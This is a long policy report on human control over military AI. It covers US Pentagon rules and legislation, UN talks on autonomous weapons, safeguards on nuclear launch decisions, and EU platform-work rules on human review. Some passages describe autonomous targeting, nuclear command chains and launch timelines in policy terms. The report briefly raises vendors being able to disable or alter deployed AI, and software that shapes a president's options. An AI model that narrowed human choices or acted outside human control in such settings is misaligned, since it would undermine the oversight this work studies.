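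Both sides had a point. Elected governments, not companies, should decide how an army fights, and a commander cannot rely on a supplier that may object halfway through an operation. But an "any lawful use" contract limits the military less than it seems to, because no American statute forbids autonomous weapons as such. Beyond the law of war, the remaining protection is Directive 3000.09, which the department can rewrite. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February and published terms that bar its systems from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. That term may add little, since the policy does not require a human to approve each target.

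### The revision ordered in June

The White House took the Pentagon's side in NSPM-11, the memorandum of 5 June. It requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that American forces depend on. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. In *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Freedberg (2026) interprets the memorandum as an offer of closer partnership to companies that comply with Pentagon demands.

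The memorandum gives little detail on what the new Directive 3000.09 should contain, except that it should respect the chain of command, keep pace with the technology and follow the memorandum's four aims of adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The phrase "human judgment" does not appear, and human oversight is mentioned only once, in a criticism of America's competitors for neglecting it. The passage on accountability holds commanders responsible for respecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties, but does not mention the choice of targets.

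It also rescinds President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its attached guidance, which had listed prohibited uses of AI, including one concerning nuclear weapons. A classified annex was due within the same 90 days, so some of the new policy may never become public. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Horowitz and Vinh Nguyen, also discusses what Congress should do next.

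By early December, three months after the deadline, the new edition was still not public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or may be keeping the text private, so the 2023 edition remains the only one that anyone outside the Pentagon can apply.

Meanwhile, the department is building an organisation to use far more of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan dated 30 November for a new four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes and reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. The plan sets dates for career fields, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander, but does not appear to set one for the directive. The planners note that the defence secretary can delegate existing authorities if Congress does not legislate in time.

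*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers an October report by a congressional watchdog, in which officials acknowledged that AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines. The projects surveyed included target recognition. The directive requires projects to follow the Pentagon's principles for ethical AI, so these lapses could also breach the directive, depending on which guidelines the projects neglected.

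### The defence bill in Congress

The annual defence bill is the most likely way to write the rule into law. A committee sent the Senate's version for fiscal year 2027, *S. 4784* (U.S. Congress, 2026), to the full Senate on 15 June. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Other provisions would write parts of the directive's testing rules into law and require the department to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. Some of these came from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who argued that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm".

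NOTUS noted that the bill does not detail what human judgment would look like. The old dispute about what "appropriate" means would therefore continue under the statute. The bill would still give the requirement more legal force, because a later defence secretary could interpret it loosely but could not delete it.

The House bill, U.S. Congress' *H. R. 8800* (2026), is further along. It passed the House in July by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines, according to Williams (2026), in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. However, the reporting on human judgment concerns the Senate's text. Both chambers have to agree on a single version, so the Senate's provisions depend on what House negotiators will accept. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, describes a year of open friction between Congress and the Pentagon, which may help those provisions.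 The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for firmer limits in the final text. The Project On Government Oversight's *POGO’s FY27 NDAA Recommendations, Revisited* describes the bill as "almost done", but it does not appear to have become law by early December.

Another Senate bill, S. 4697, shows how legislators might keep the Pentagon from quietly changing a law's meaning by revising its own policy. The definitions in the text published by the U.S. Congress refer to the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for responsible AI "as in effect on January 1, 2025". If the bill passed in that form, later revisions to the strategy would not change what the statute means.

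## Human control in international statements on weapons

Diplomats at the United Nations in Geneva have argued since 2014 over how much human control autonomous weapons need, and many governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control" to the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text that calls for control and human judgment, but in November they could not agree to negotiate a treaty based on it.

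### What makes control meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article that obliges states to review the legality of new weapons. The group began using it in 2013 and argued from two cases that it expected almost everyone to reject. In one, a machine applies force without human control. In the other, a person presses a "fire" button whenever a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation. If the second case does not count as control, then control requires more than a person's presence.

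Lists of the elements of human control vary, but four usually appear. The weapon must behave predictably. Its user needs accurate information about the target, the surroundings and the weapon. Someone must limit the types of target and the area and duration of use. A person must be able to intervene in time.

Suppose again that a commander sends ten munitions to search 20 square kilometres for enemy radars for 30 minutes. This can satisfy the American directive. It can also meet the stricter standard if the munitions react only to that kind of radar, the commander knows that nothing civilian in the area resembles it, and an operator can call them off. The time limit matters because the commander's knowledge of the area dates from the launch. A civilian lorry that drives in at 40 km/h during the search can have come from at most 20 kilometres away. If the search lasts six hours, it can have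 come from 240 kilometres away, and the commander does not know what other traffic may arrive.

The two standards differ more when control is missing. Article 36 (2024) says states must not permit any weapon or practice that lacks meaningful human control. The group also supported a sentence in a July 2024 UN draft that counted a weapon as autonomous if it needed only "nominal human input after activation". That sentence would have covered a drone that marks 148 people and waits for an operator to click on each one. American policy treats such a drone as semi-autonomous. The December 2025 draft no longer included the sentence.

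### The Red Cross position

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand and predict, and those designed or used to target people. It would allow other autonomous weapons, with human supervision and limits on targets, area, duration and scale. Many states support this two-tier approach, though they do not all agree with the ICRC on which weapons to ban.

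The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the reasons for the ban on targeting people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing, because the law protects wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. The other reasons are that police forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort, and that armed groups and criminals might acquire them.

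The proposed ban covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines. In both cases, the person who deploys the weapon does not know who will trigger it.

The ICRC also wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, missiles and warships. A civilian bus carrying troops can be a lawful target while it does so, but may be full of civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. A tank remains a military object. Under the rule, an army would give up some lawful targets, such as commandeered lorries, but make fewer mistakes of this kind.

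### From the 2019 principles to the 2026 text

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, including a 1995 ban on blinding lasers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the member states asked in 2013 for informal expert meetings, which took place from 2014 to 2016. A formal group of governmental experts (GGE) followed.

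In 2019 the member states endorsed 11 guiding principles. Under these principles, the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans must remain responsible for decisions on their use because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. The principles refer to "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, but they do not require human control. A government could therefore argue that its engineers provided this interaction years before the weapon fired.

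The experts then spent three years on a more detailed text. The version of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. It lists measures that states "should" take:

- operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
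- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, for example by learning during use;
- make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable itself;
- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

These are largely the elements of meaningful human control under another name.

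The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. Its definition, quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers weapons and components that together can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to a UN transcript, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, stated the group's understanding for the record: "What matters is what a system is capable of doing." The American directive depends partly on intended use, so a drone sold as semi-autonomous but able to complete the mission alone would fit the UN definition more clearly than the directive's. Neither the group nor the directive counts choosing a class of target as selecting a target.

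Article 36 (2025) had objected to an earlier phrase in the definition, "an integrated combination", because it could imply that all the parts must sit in one physical unit. The final wording requires only that they operate "together". However, EJIL: Talk! points out that in a network, a different sensor may supply the data for each attack, so it may be impossible to determine in advance which equipment belongs to the weapon. A state might then have to review the legality of assets that are not weapons.

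The provisions on control became weaker in the last weeks. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement from 1 September, Human Rights Watch asked that "human" apply to both "judgment" and "control". After the report was adopted, the American delegation referred to "control and human judgment", a word order that leaves open who or what exercises the control. France maintained that the report still affirms control by humans, while Italy described the control as exercised "directly or indirectly". These statements come from the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting a week later.

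France listed limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission among the elements missing from the text. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgment and control. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and Switzerland also regretted omissions. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), a report in the South Korean news magazine 한겨레21, also found that wording on human control and protection was missing. The experts could adopt the text only if nobody objected, so any delegation could demand deletions in return for its consent.

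### The Review Conference of November 2026

Pressure for a treaty had been growing. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of binding rules. The second count is broader because a state can favour a treaty without supporting this text.

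The conference ended on 21 November after an all-night session. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report, attributes the collapse of the treaty mandate to Russian objections. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led the push to negotiate a treaty within a year. All 128 members had to agree, so the majority accepted a weaker mandate.

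The experts' old mandate was to "formulate" a set of elements of an instrument, but they are now "to elaborate by consensus" the instrument itself, which may have no legal force. They are to continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the result should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report. Writing a whole instrument is a step forward, but a state that blocked the treaty mandate in November can also block a recommendation for a binding text.

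The UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president had called in 2023 for a treaty by 2026, and they renewed their appeal in August. Three days after the conference, the ICRC's president raised the subject in a speech to the UN Security Council. According to the title of the published speech (ICRC, 2026), no weapon should put hostilities "beyond the limits of human control".

### Declarations and votes outside the convention

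Governments have also made non-binding political statements, most of them about military AI in general. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023. A separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM) began in The Hague that year. The UN General Assembly adopts non-binding resolutions specifically on autonomous weapons.

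| Text | What it asks for | Support | Positions of major powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | A responsible human chain of command; appropriate care; the ability to deactivate systems | Nearly 60 states | US leads; Russia, China and India have not joined |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | Safeguards and human oversight | About 60 states | US and China joined |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | Human involvement, including measures on judgment and control over force | About 60 states | US joined; China did not |
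| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | Human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons; clear chains of command | 35 of 85 attending | US and China did not join |
| General Assembly resolution 78/241, 2023 | A UN report on states' views | 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions | US for; Russia and India against; China abstained |
| General Assembly resolution 79/62, 2024 | Consultations in New York | 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions | US for; Russia against |
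| General Assembly resolution 80/57, 2025 | Completion of the Geneva text | 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions | US and Russia against; China abstained |

The Political Declaration does not call for a person to approve targets, which is consistent with the American view that the right level of human judgment varies. The Seoul text is closer to the Geneva language but lets each state decide what is appropriate.

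The votes show broad support for continuing to work on the subject, but they do not show that 164 governments are committed to a ban. Resolution 80/57 of the UN General Assembly only calls on the CCW's members to complete their text "with a view to future negotiations". The United States voted for the two earlier resolutions but against this one. That change matters more than the totals, because a treaty without the largest military powers would not cover many of the weapons in question.

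### A new treaty or existing law

All sides agree that the law of war already applies to autonomous weapons. It requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take precautions. Russia and the United States oppose a new binding instrument because they consider existing law sufficient, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. In September Russia accepted that human control helps to ensure compliance, but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. It also argued that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war. The American delegation preferred to clarify how existing rules apply and have states share their practices voluntarily.

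India wants the expert talks to continue and has warned against stigmatising emerging technologies. China supports developing rules within the convention, but its 2022 proposal to ban "unacceptable" weapons covers only those that combine several features. One of these features is that nobody can stop the weapon once it starts, so the ban would not cover a weapon with an off switch.

In Türkiye's view, which was the most clearly stated, a rule on control would add nothing to existing law. Shortly before the September adoption, Türkiye recorded that the references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" (international humanitarian law, the law of war). It also did not accept that they require constant direct control. This is a fair reading of the drafts, because if control is needed only to ensure compliance with the law, a weapon that complies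 without control breaks no rule.

Supporters of a treaty reply that the law of war places duties on states and people, not machines, and that this leaves a gap in accountability. Suppose a commander launches a weapon in good faith and its software causes it to kill a family. The state may be responsible, but the commander probably committed no war crime, because that normally requires intent or recklessness. Under a rule on control, launching a weapon whose effects nobody could foresee would itself be a breach. The ban on indiscriminate attacks already covers the worst of these cases. A treaty could add fixed limits on time, area and targets that do not depend on each army's interpretation, which is the legal clarity Austria asks for.

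The ICRC's proposed ban on using autonomous weapons to target people would change the law most. Suppose an autonomous drone hunts soldiers along two kilometres of trench in an area that civilians left months ago. Of the 40 soldiers there, three are wounded and two are trying to surrender. Existing law forbids attacking those five but does not forbid the drone itself, so a defence ministry's lawyers could approve it if they believed it recognised surrender reliably. The ban would rule out the drone however reliable it was.

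The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would apply whatever a weapons review found. This is a strength, because outsiders rarely see such reviews, and soldiers cannot surrender to software that misreads them. But the ban would also apply to a future drone that recognised surrender better than a frightened conscript does. No government is known to have published tests showing that a drone can do this, so the ICRC has the better case for now. Its argument would be weaker against a weapon that had passed independent tests of how well it recognises wounded and surrendering people.

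States that want a ban could negotiate it outside the CCW, as they did with anti-personnel mines after the CCW produced only restrictions. More than 160 states joined the mine treaty, but the United States, Russia, China and India never did, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because of the threat from Russia. In September Russia, India and South Africa warned against moving the talks on autonomous weapons out of the CCW or creating parallel rules. South Africa also wants a negotiating mandate, which Russia refused to accept in November.

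## Human control of nuclear launch decisions

The United States and China have backed few of the same texts on autonomous weapons, but in November 2024 they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### The sentence from Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. They signed no joint document, and each government published its own summary. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has the same wording except for "stressed" in place of "affirmed". The ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents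 in Lima* (2024) uses "affirmed". Governments that disagree often publish different accounts of a meeting, so the nearly identical wording is some evidence of a real agreement.

In *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), China's state news agency Xinhua reported that the leaders stressed human control, "instead of AI", over the decision. The official sentence does not mention AI, so it is broader. For example, a relay that fired missiles whenever seismographs registered an explosion would take the decision out of human hands without using any AI.

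The sentence defines none of its terms. "Human" could mean a head of state or a lieutenant in a bunker, and "control" could mean making the decision or only being able to stop a machine from carrying out its own. The leaders affirmed a need but did not promise to meet it. The statement is not backed by a treaty and includes no means of verification.

In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a transcript from Lima, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called the U.S.-China statement on human control of nuclear weapons the two countries' first on the subject and a basic principle to build on. He saw no imminent risk that anyone would give AI control of nuclear weapons. Asked whether the Trump administration had given any assurance that it would carry out the agreement, Sullivan replied, "No, obviously not."

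Verification would be difficult even if both governments wanted it. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update could remove people from a command centre's work without changing anything visible from outside. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, presents a more hopeful view of agreements on military AI. Because the technology has commercial origins, some of its testing standards are public, and governments can refer to them without exposing secret programmes. That would help two governments agree on how to test a warning system, but neither could confirm that the other had installed the tested version.

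### Informing and executing

In a July 2022 paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France committed to maintaining "human control and involvement" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" sovereign decisions on using nuclear weapons. The US Nuclear Posture Review that October committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use.

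In October 2024, three weeks before Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, the Biden administration barred national security agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The ban, in a framework issued with National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), followed a promise in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human involved in these actions. Agencies could still use AI to help the people involved.

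The Lima sentence covers only "the decision to use". China may have been unwilling to accept more. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* mentions that China had reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks for months. Two months before Lima, China also declined to join the Seoul summit's text on military AI, which had a clause on nuclear weapons. When a reporter asked whether Beijing had changed its position, Sullivan left it to the Chinese to answer.

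The United States also appears to have dropped the broader wording to suit other governments. Its first draft of the Political Declaration on military AI, in February 2023, contained the sentence about informing and executing, but the version that other states joined that November did not.

A rule that reserves only the launch decision to humans lets a government automate everything before and after it. A president could make a free choice based on a warning that no person had checked, and software could carry out a forged order with no one able to notice.

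### From sensor to launch

The chain from a suspected attack to a nuclear response has roughly six stages. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars later detect the missiles. Officers assess whether the attack is real and how large it is. Military commanders and other advisers describe the options, including the targets. The leader decides, and in the United States the President needs nobody's consent. A command centre then sends a coded order. Missile, submarine or bomber crews check that the order is authentic and carry it out.

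Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2025, in force since December 2024, states as policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from commanders and the principle that people must act to execute a presidential decision. A clause in the Senate's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would bar AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

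| Stage | Lima sentence | 2022 paper, 2022 review and 2024 framework | Defence act for 2025 | Senate clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Not covered | Covered if "critical" | Not covered | Not covered |
| Assessment | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Advice | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Decision | Covered | Taken for granted | Taken for granted | Covered |
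| Order | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Launch | Unclear | Covered | Covered | Unclear |

A broader reading of the Lima sentence would also cover early warning, since people arguably do not control a decision if software determines what they believe about the attack. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly in the SCHUFA case, treating a credit score as the decision because lenders relied on it so heavily. But no court will interpret the Lima sentence, and a government that wanted to automate its early warning would choose the literal reading.

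The broader wordings also have a weakness, because an officer could meet their requirement for a person's involvement by clicking "confirm" on every alarm. They also don't specify which actions are "critical". Software has long filtered satellite data before anyone sees them, and having people examine every infrared signal would be impractical. But if a filter wrongly discarded a real launch or passed on a false one, that error could matter more than anything the officers did afterwards.

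None of the wordings covers AI outside a country's own chain of command. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that American and Chinese experts want both governments to prepare for an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network. The government under attack might have only minutes to decide whether the other was responsible. A human would make that decision, so the crisis would not breach the Lima commitment.

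### Petrov, Perimeter and launch under attack

On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system indicated an American missile launch, and then four more. He had to judge the alarm and report to headquarters. Five missiles seemed too few for a first strike, and he distrusted the new system, so he reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had caused the false alarm.

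Petrov assessed a warning and had no authority to launch. If software had done his job and passed the alarm on as genuine, Soviet leaders would still have decided whether to launch, which would have satisfied the Lima sentence. The 2022 wordings would have required a person at Petrov's desk, but not one willing to doubt the computer, and a more obedient officer might have passed the alarm to his superiors.

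The Petrov episode is weaker evidence for human judgment than its fame suggests. Petrov later said that he had been far from certain, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation anyway. A modern model trained on years of satellite data might also recognise the glare. The 1979 false alarm at the North American air defence command is a more useful example. Exercise data got into a live computer and appeared to show a mass Soviet attack, but officers dismissed it within minutes because other sensors showed nothing. This suggests that a person at the assessment stage is most valuable if they have a second source of information to check the first against, which none of the wordings requires.

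The Soviet Perimeter system, which entered service in the mid-1980s, was meant to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. By most accounts the leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the general staff, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders directly to the nuclear missiles. Russia has reportedly kept the system in some form.

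On this account, Perimeter meets the Lima test because the officers in the bunker decide whether to launch. It does not meet the 2022 wording at the execution stage because the missiles receive their orders with no crew to check them. The American versions fit Perimeter badly because they mention only decisions by the President, while the system exists for when the leaders are dead.

Soviet planners reportedly considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. The only human decision would have been to switch it on, perhaps hours before any attack. A government could claim that this was "the decision to use". The better answer is that the leaders would have set a condition for launch without deciding whether to respond to a particular attack on the evidence available at the time. The Lima sentence allows either interpretation.

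In a launch under attack, a country fires its missiles before the incoming ones can destroy them. Suppose the first warheads will land 30 minutes after the attacker launches. Detection and assessment take five minutes, and getting the president and advisers onto a secure call takes another five. The crews need the order by minute 20 to get their missiles clear in time. That leaves the president ten minutes to hear the evidence, consider the options and choose. If the attacker fired from a submarine close to the coast, the president could have no time to decide.

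A launch under these conditions satisfies every wording as long as people take part at each stage. The president, however, like the bank employee with 90 seconds for each file, has little time to do more than accept or reject the assessment. AI could give the president more time by shortening the assessment, but it could also make things worse by delivering a confident recommendation that nobody could examine in ten minutes. Ten minutes also makes it hard to maintain the official position, which General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, gave in October 2024, that AI should support nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions.

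### What survives of the American rule

NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, rescinded and replaced NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The 2024 framework was part of that guidance, so its explicit prohibition on removing the human lapsed too. NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons.

The memorandum defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals" through which people exercise authority, and one of its stated aims is to safeguard that chain. A program that issued launch orders would arguably have no place in it, so the President should not be taken to have authorised software to launch missiles. This argument applies to the launch decision and the order, but not to the assessment of a warning.

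The statement of policy in the 2025 defence act still stands, because a president cannot repeal a statute by memorandum. It is the strongest remaining public rule and covers the execution of launch decisions well. However, it is worded as what AI use "should not" do, carries no penalty, and does not cover the stages that inform the President, such as early-warning work like Petrov's.

Pentagon policy adds some protection. The department's long-standing directive on nuclear surety requires positive measures to prevent the arming or launch of a nuclear weapon unless a competent authority orders it. Missile crews also work in pairs so no officer can launch alone. These rules guard against accidents and rogue officers, but it is less clear how they would apply to software that the competent authority had approved. Directive 3000.09 does not exclude nuclear weapons, but it requires only "appropriate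 levels of human judgment" and is under revision.

The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review set out the policy of an earlier administration, and no law obliges later administrations to follow it. The United States does not appear to have withdrawn the paper it submitted with Britain and France that year, but that paper is not enforceable either.

The classified annex to NSPM-11 and a new policy on AI in national security systems, both due by 3 September 2026, might contain a replacement for the lost prohibition. Under the memorandum, the policy should match the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate, but those agencies do not control nuclear missiles, so their rules are an unlikely model for a launch provision. As far as the public record shows, the United States still has a rule on executing nuclear decisions but no longer has one in force that requires people to take part in informing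 them.

### The Senate's clause

The clause in the Senate's defence bill would make the narrower rule law. Liang describes the clause as a categorical prohibition on using AI and autonomy for the decision to launch or detonate. It revives a 2023 bipartisan effort by Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck. Their bill would have denied funds for any autonomous weapon that launched a nuclear weapon, or selected targets for one, without meaningful human control.

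The committee left targeting out of its clause, although Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons in a separate bill on 2 June, eight days before the committee approved its text. The omission suggests that the clause should not be read to cover the advice given to the President. Software could then draw up the list of options from which the President chooses, and could exclude restraint by leaving it off the list.

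Still, the clause would improve on the existing statement of policy because it prohibits something. Unlike the Lima sentence or a memorandum, it would also bind future presidents until Congress repealed it. A president might object that it interferes with the commander-in-chief's powers, but it would be hard to argue that those powers include giving the decision away.

The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (S. 4784)*. Gillibrand and Mark Kelly voted against it, though the text included parts of Kelly's proposals on human responsibility. The House version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. The bill, including this clause, was apparently not yet law in early December 2026.

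The same Senate bill reinforces a ban on reducing the alert level of the country's land-based missiles or cutting their number below 400. A launch under attack is meant to save these missiles. Congress would therefore ensure that a person makes the launch decision, but would also preserve the conditions that give that person only about ten minutes to make it.

### The United Nations and the summits of 2026

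On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on the risks of integrating AI into the command, control and communications of nuclear weapons, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. It calls for human control and oversight of these systems and urges nuclear-armed states to declare in their published doctrines that AI will not initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons. It goes beyond the Lima statement by covering the whole command system. The United States voted against it, although its own 2022 wording was at least as demanding. Russia, which is not known to have made any comparable commitment, also voted against it.

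The next NPT review conference, four years after the American, British and French paper, ended without agreement on 22 May 2026, even though the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had expired in February. Perry World House says governments have still made no formal commitment to renounce AI launch decisions, which is correct if a meeting summary does not count as a formal commitment.

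Trump and Xi have since come close to restating the Lima commitment. After Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026, the Chinese summary included the phrase "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, thinks the phrase echoes Lima, though it does not mention nuclear weapons. The American summary announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the administration's preferred term for AI. Lonergan notes that these arrangements have no enforcement or verification and recommends judging them as confidence-building measures, which aim to prevent misunderstandings between rivals. By that standard, the incident channel may be more useful than the phrase about human control, because a government could use it to ask about a suspicious alarm.

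The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A nuclear strike is surely a major military operation, so the understanding Bessent described covers nuclear launches as well as other operations. But a person who only confirms a machine's choice is involved in a launch without controlling it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) does not mention a published text. A week later, the headline of Udinmwen's TechRadar article, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

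On 19 November, Trump and Xi also issued a declaration with Vladimir Putin, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The three leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The declaration does not mention AI or human control, although it was the obvious place for Russia to join the Lima commitment. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders announced no arms-control talks or timetable, and that Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

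## Human decision before the act and human review after it

A nuclear launch cannot be undone, so a rule on launching missiles has to require a human decision beforehand. Institutions can change most decisions about loans, jobs and online accounts later, at least in part, so legislators can either forbid the act until a person has decided or let software act and give the person affected a right to human review.

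The timing of human involvement determines whether the institution or the affected person has to do the work. If a law requires a human decision before the act, the institution must find, train and pay people to decide every case, including the great majority that nobody would dispute. An institution that skips this step acts unlawfully even if nobody complains. Under a rule of human review, the automated act takes effect at once, and a person reconsiders it only if somebody contests it. The affected person therefore has to learn of the decision, suspect that it is wrong, find the procedure and ask in time.

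Lawyers often use "human review" for both a human decision before an act and a check after it. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, describes two roles for human review in British law. It can determine whether a decision counts as "solely automated", and it can be a safeguard for decisions that do. A council officer who checks a housing refusal before the letter goes out has made a prior human decision, whatever the council calls it, while one who reopens the file after the applicant complains has carried out a human review.

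### Both forms in the Platform Work Directive

About 43 million people in the EU find work through apps, for example as couriers and drivers. The directive that the European Union adopted in October 2024 to protect them uses both human decision before the act and human review after it.

Under Article 10(5), a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any equally detrimental decision. The rule covers self-employed people as well as employees. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it has no exceptions for consent or contractual necessity. But it does not specify what the human must do or use the word "meaningful". The people who oversee a platform's systems must have the competence, training and authority to override them, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. However, that protection is in the paragraph on oversight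 and may not extend to an employee whose job is to approve suspensions.

Software may take other decisions alone, such as who gets an order, what it pays, or whether to withhold payment. Under Article 11, the worker can demand an explanation of these decisions, discuss them with a contact person who has the authority to deal with them, and ask for a review. The platform must answer a request for review in writing, with adequate reasons, within two weeks of receiving it. Article 11 covers decisions that software took "or supported", so a platform cannot avoid it by adding a human, as it can with Article 22. Workers can also use Article 11 when the platform suspends their account, even though a human has made that decision under Article 10(5). If the platform suspends an account or refuses to pay, it must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, even if the worker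 has not asked for them.

Article 11 is headed "Human review", but its paragraph on reviews only requires the platform to carry one out and does not use the word "human". A court would probably use the heading to interpret the paragraph. A platform has two weeks to reply to a request for review, but it must correct a decision that infringed a worker's rights within two weeks of making that decision, so the correction can be due before the reply. If a platform suspends a courier on 1 March and the courier asks for a review on 10 March, any correction is due by 15 March and the reply by 24 March. Article 11 also excludes self-employed people who count as "business users" under an older EU regulation, which has its own complaints procedure.

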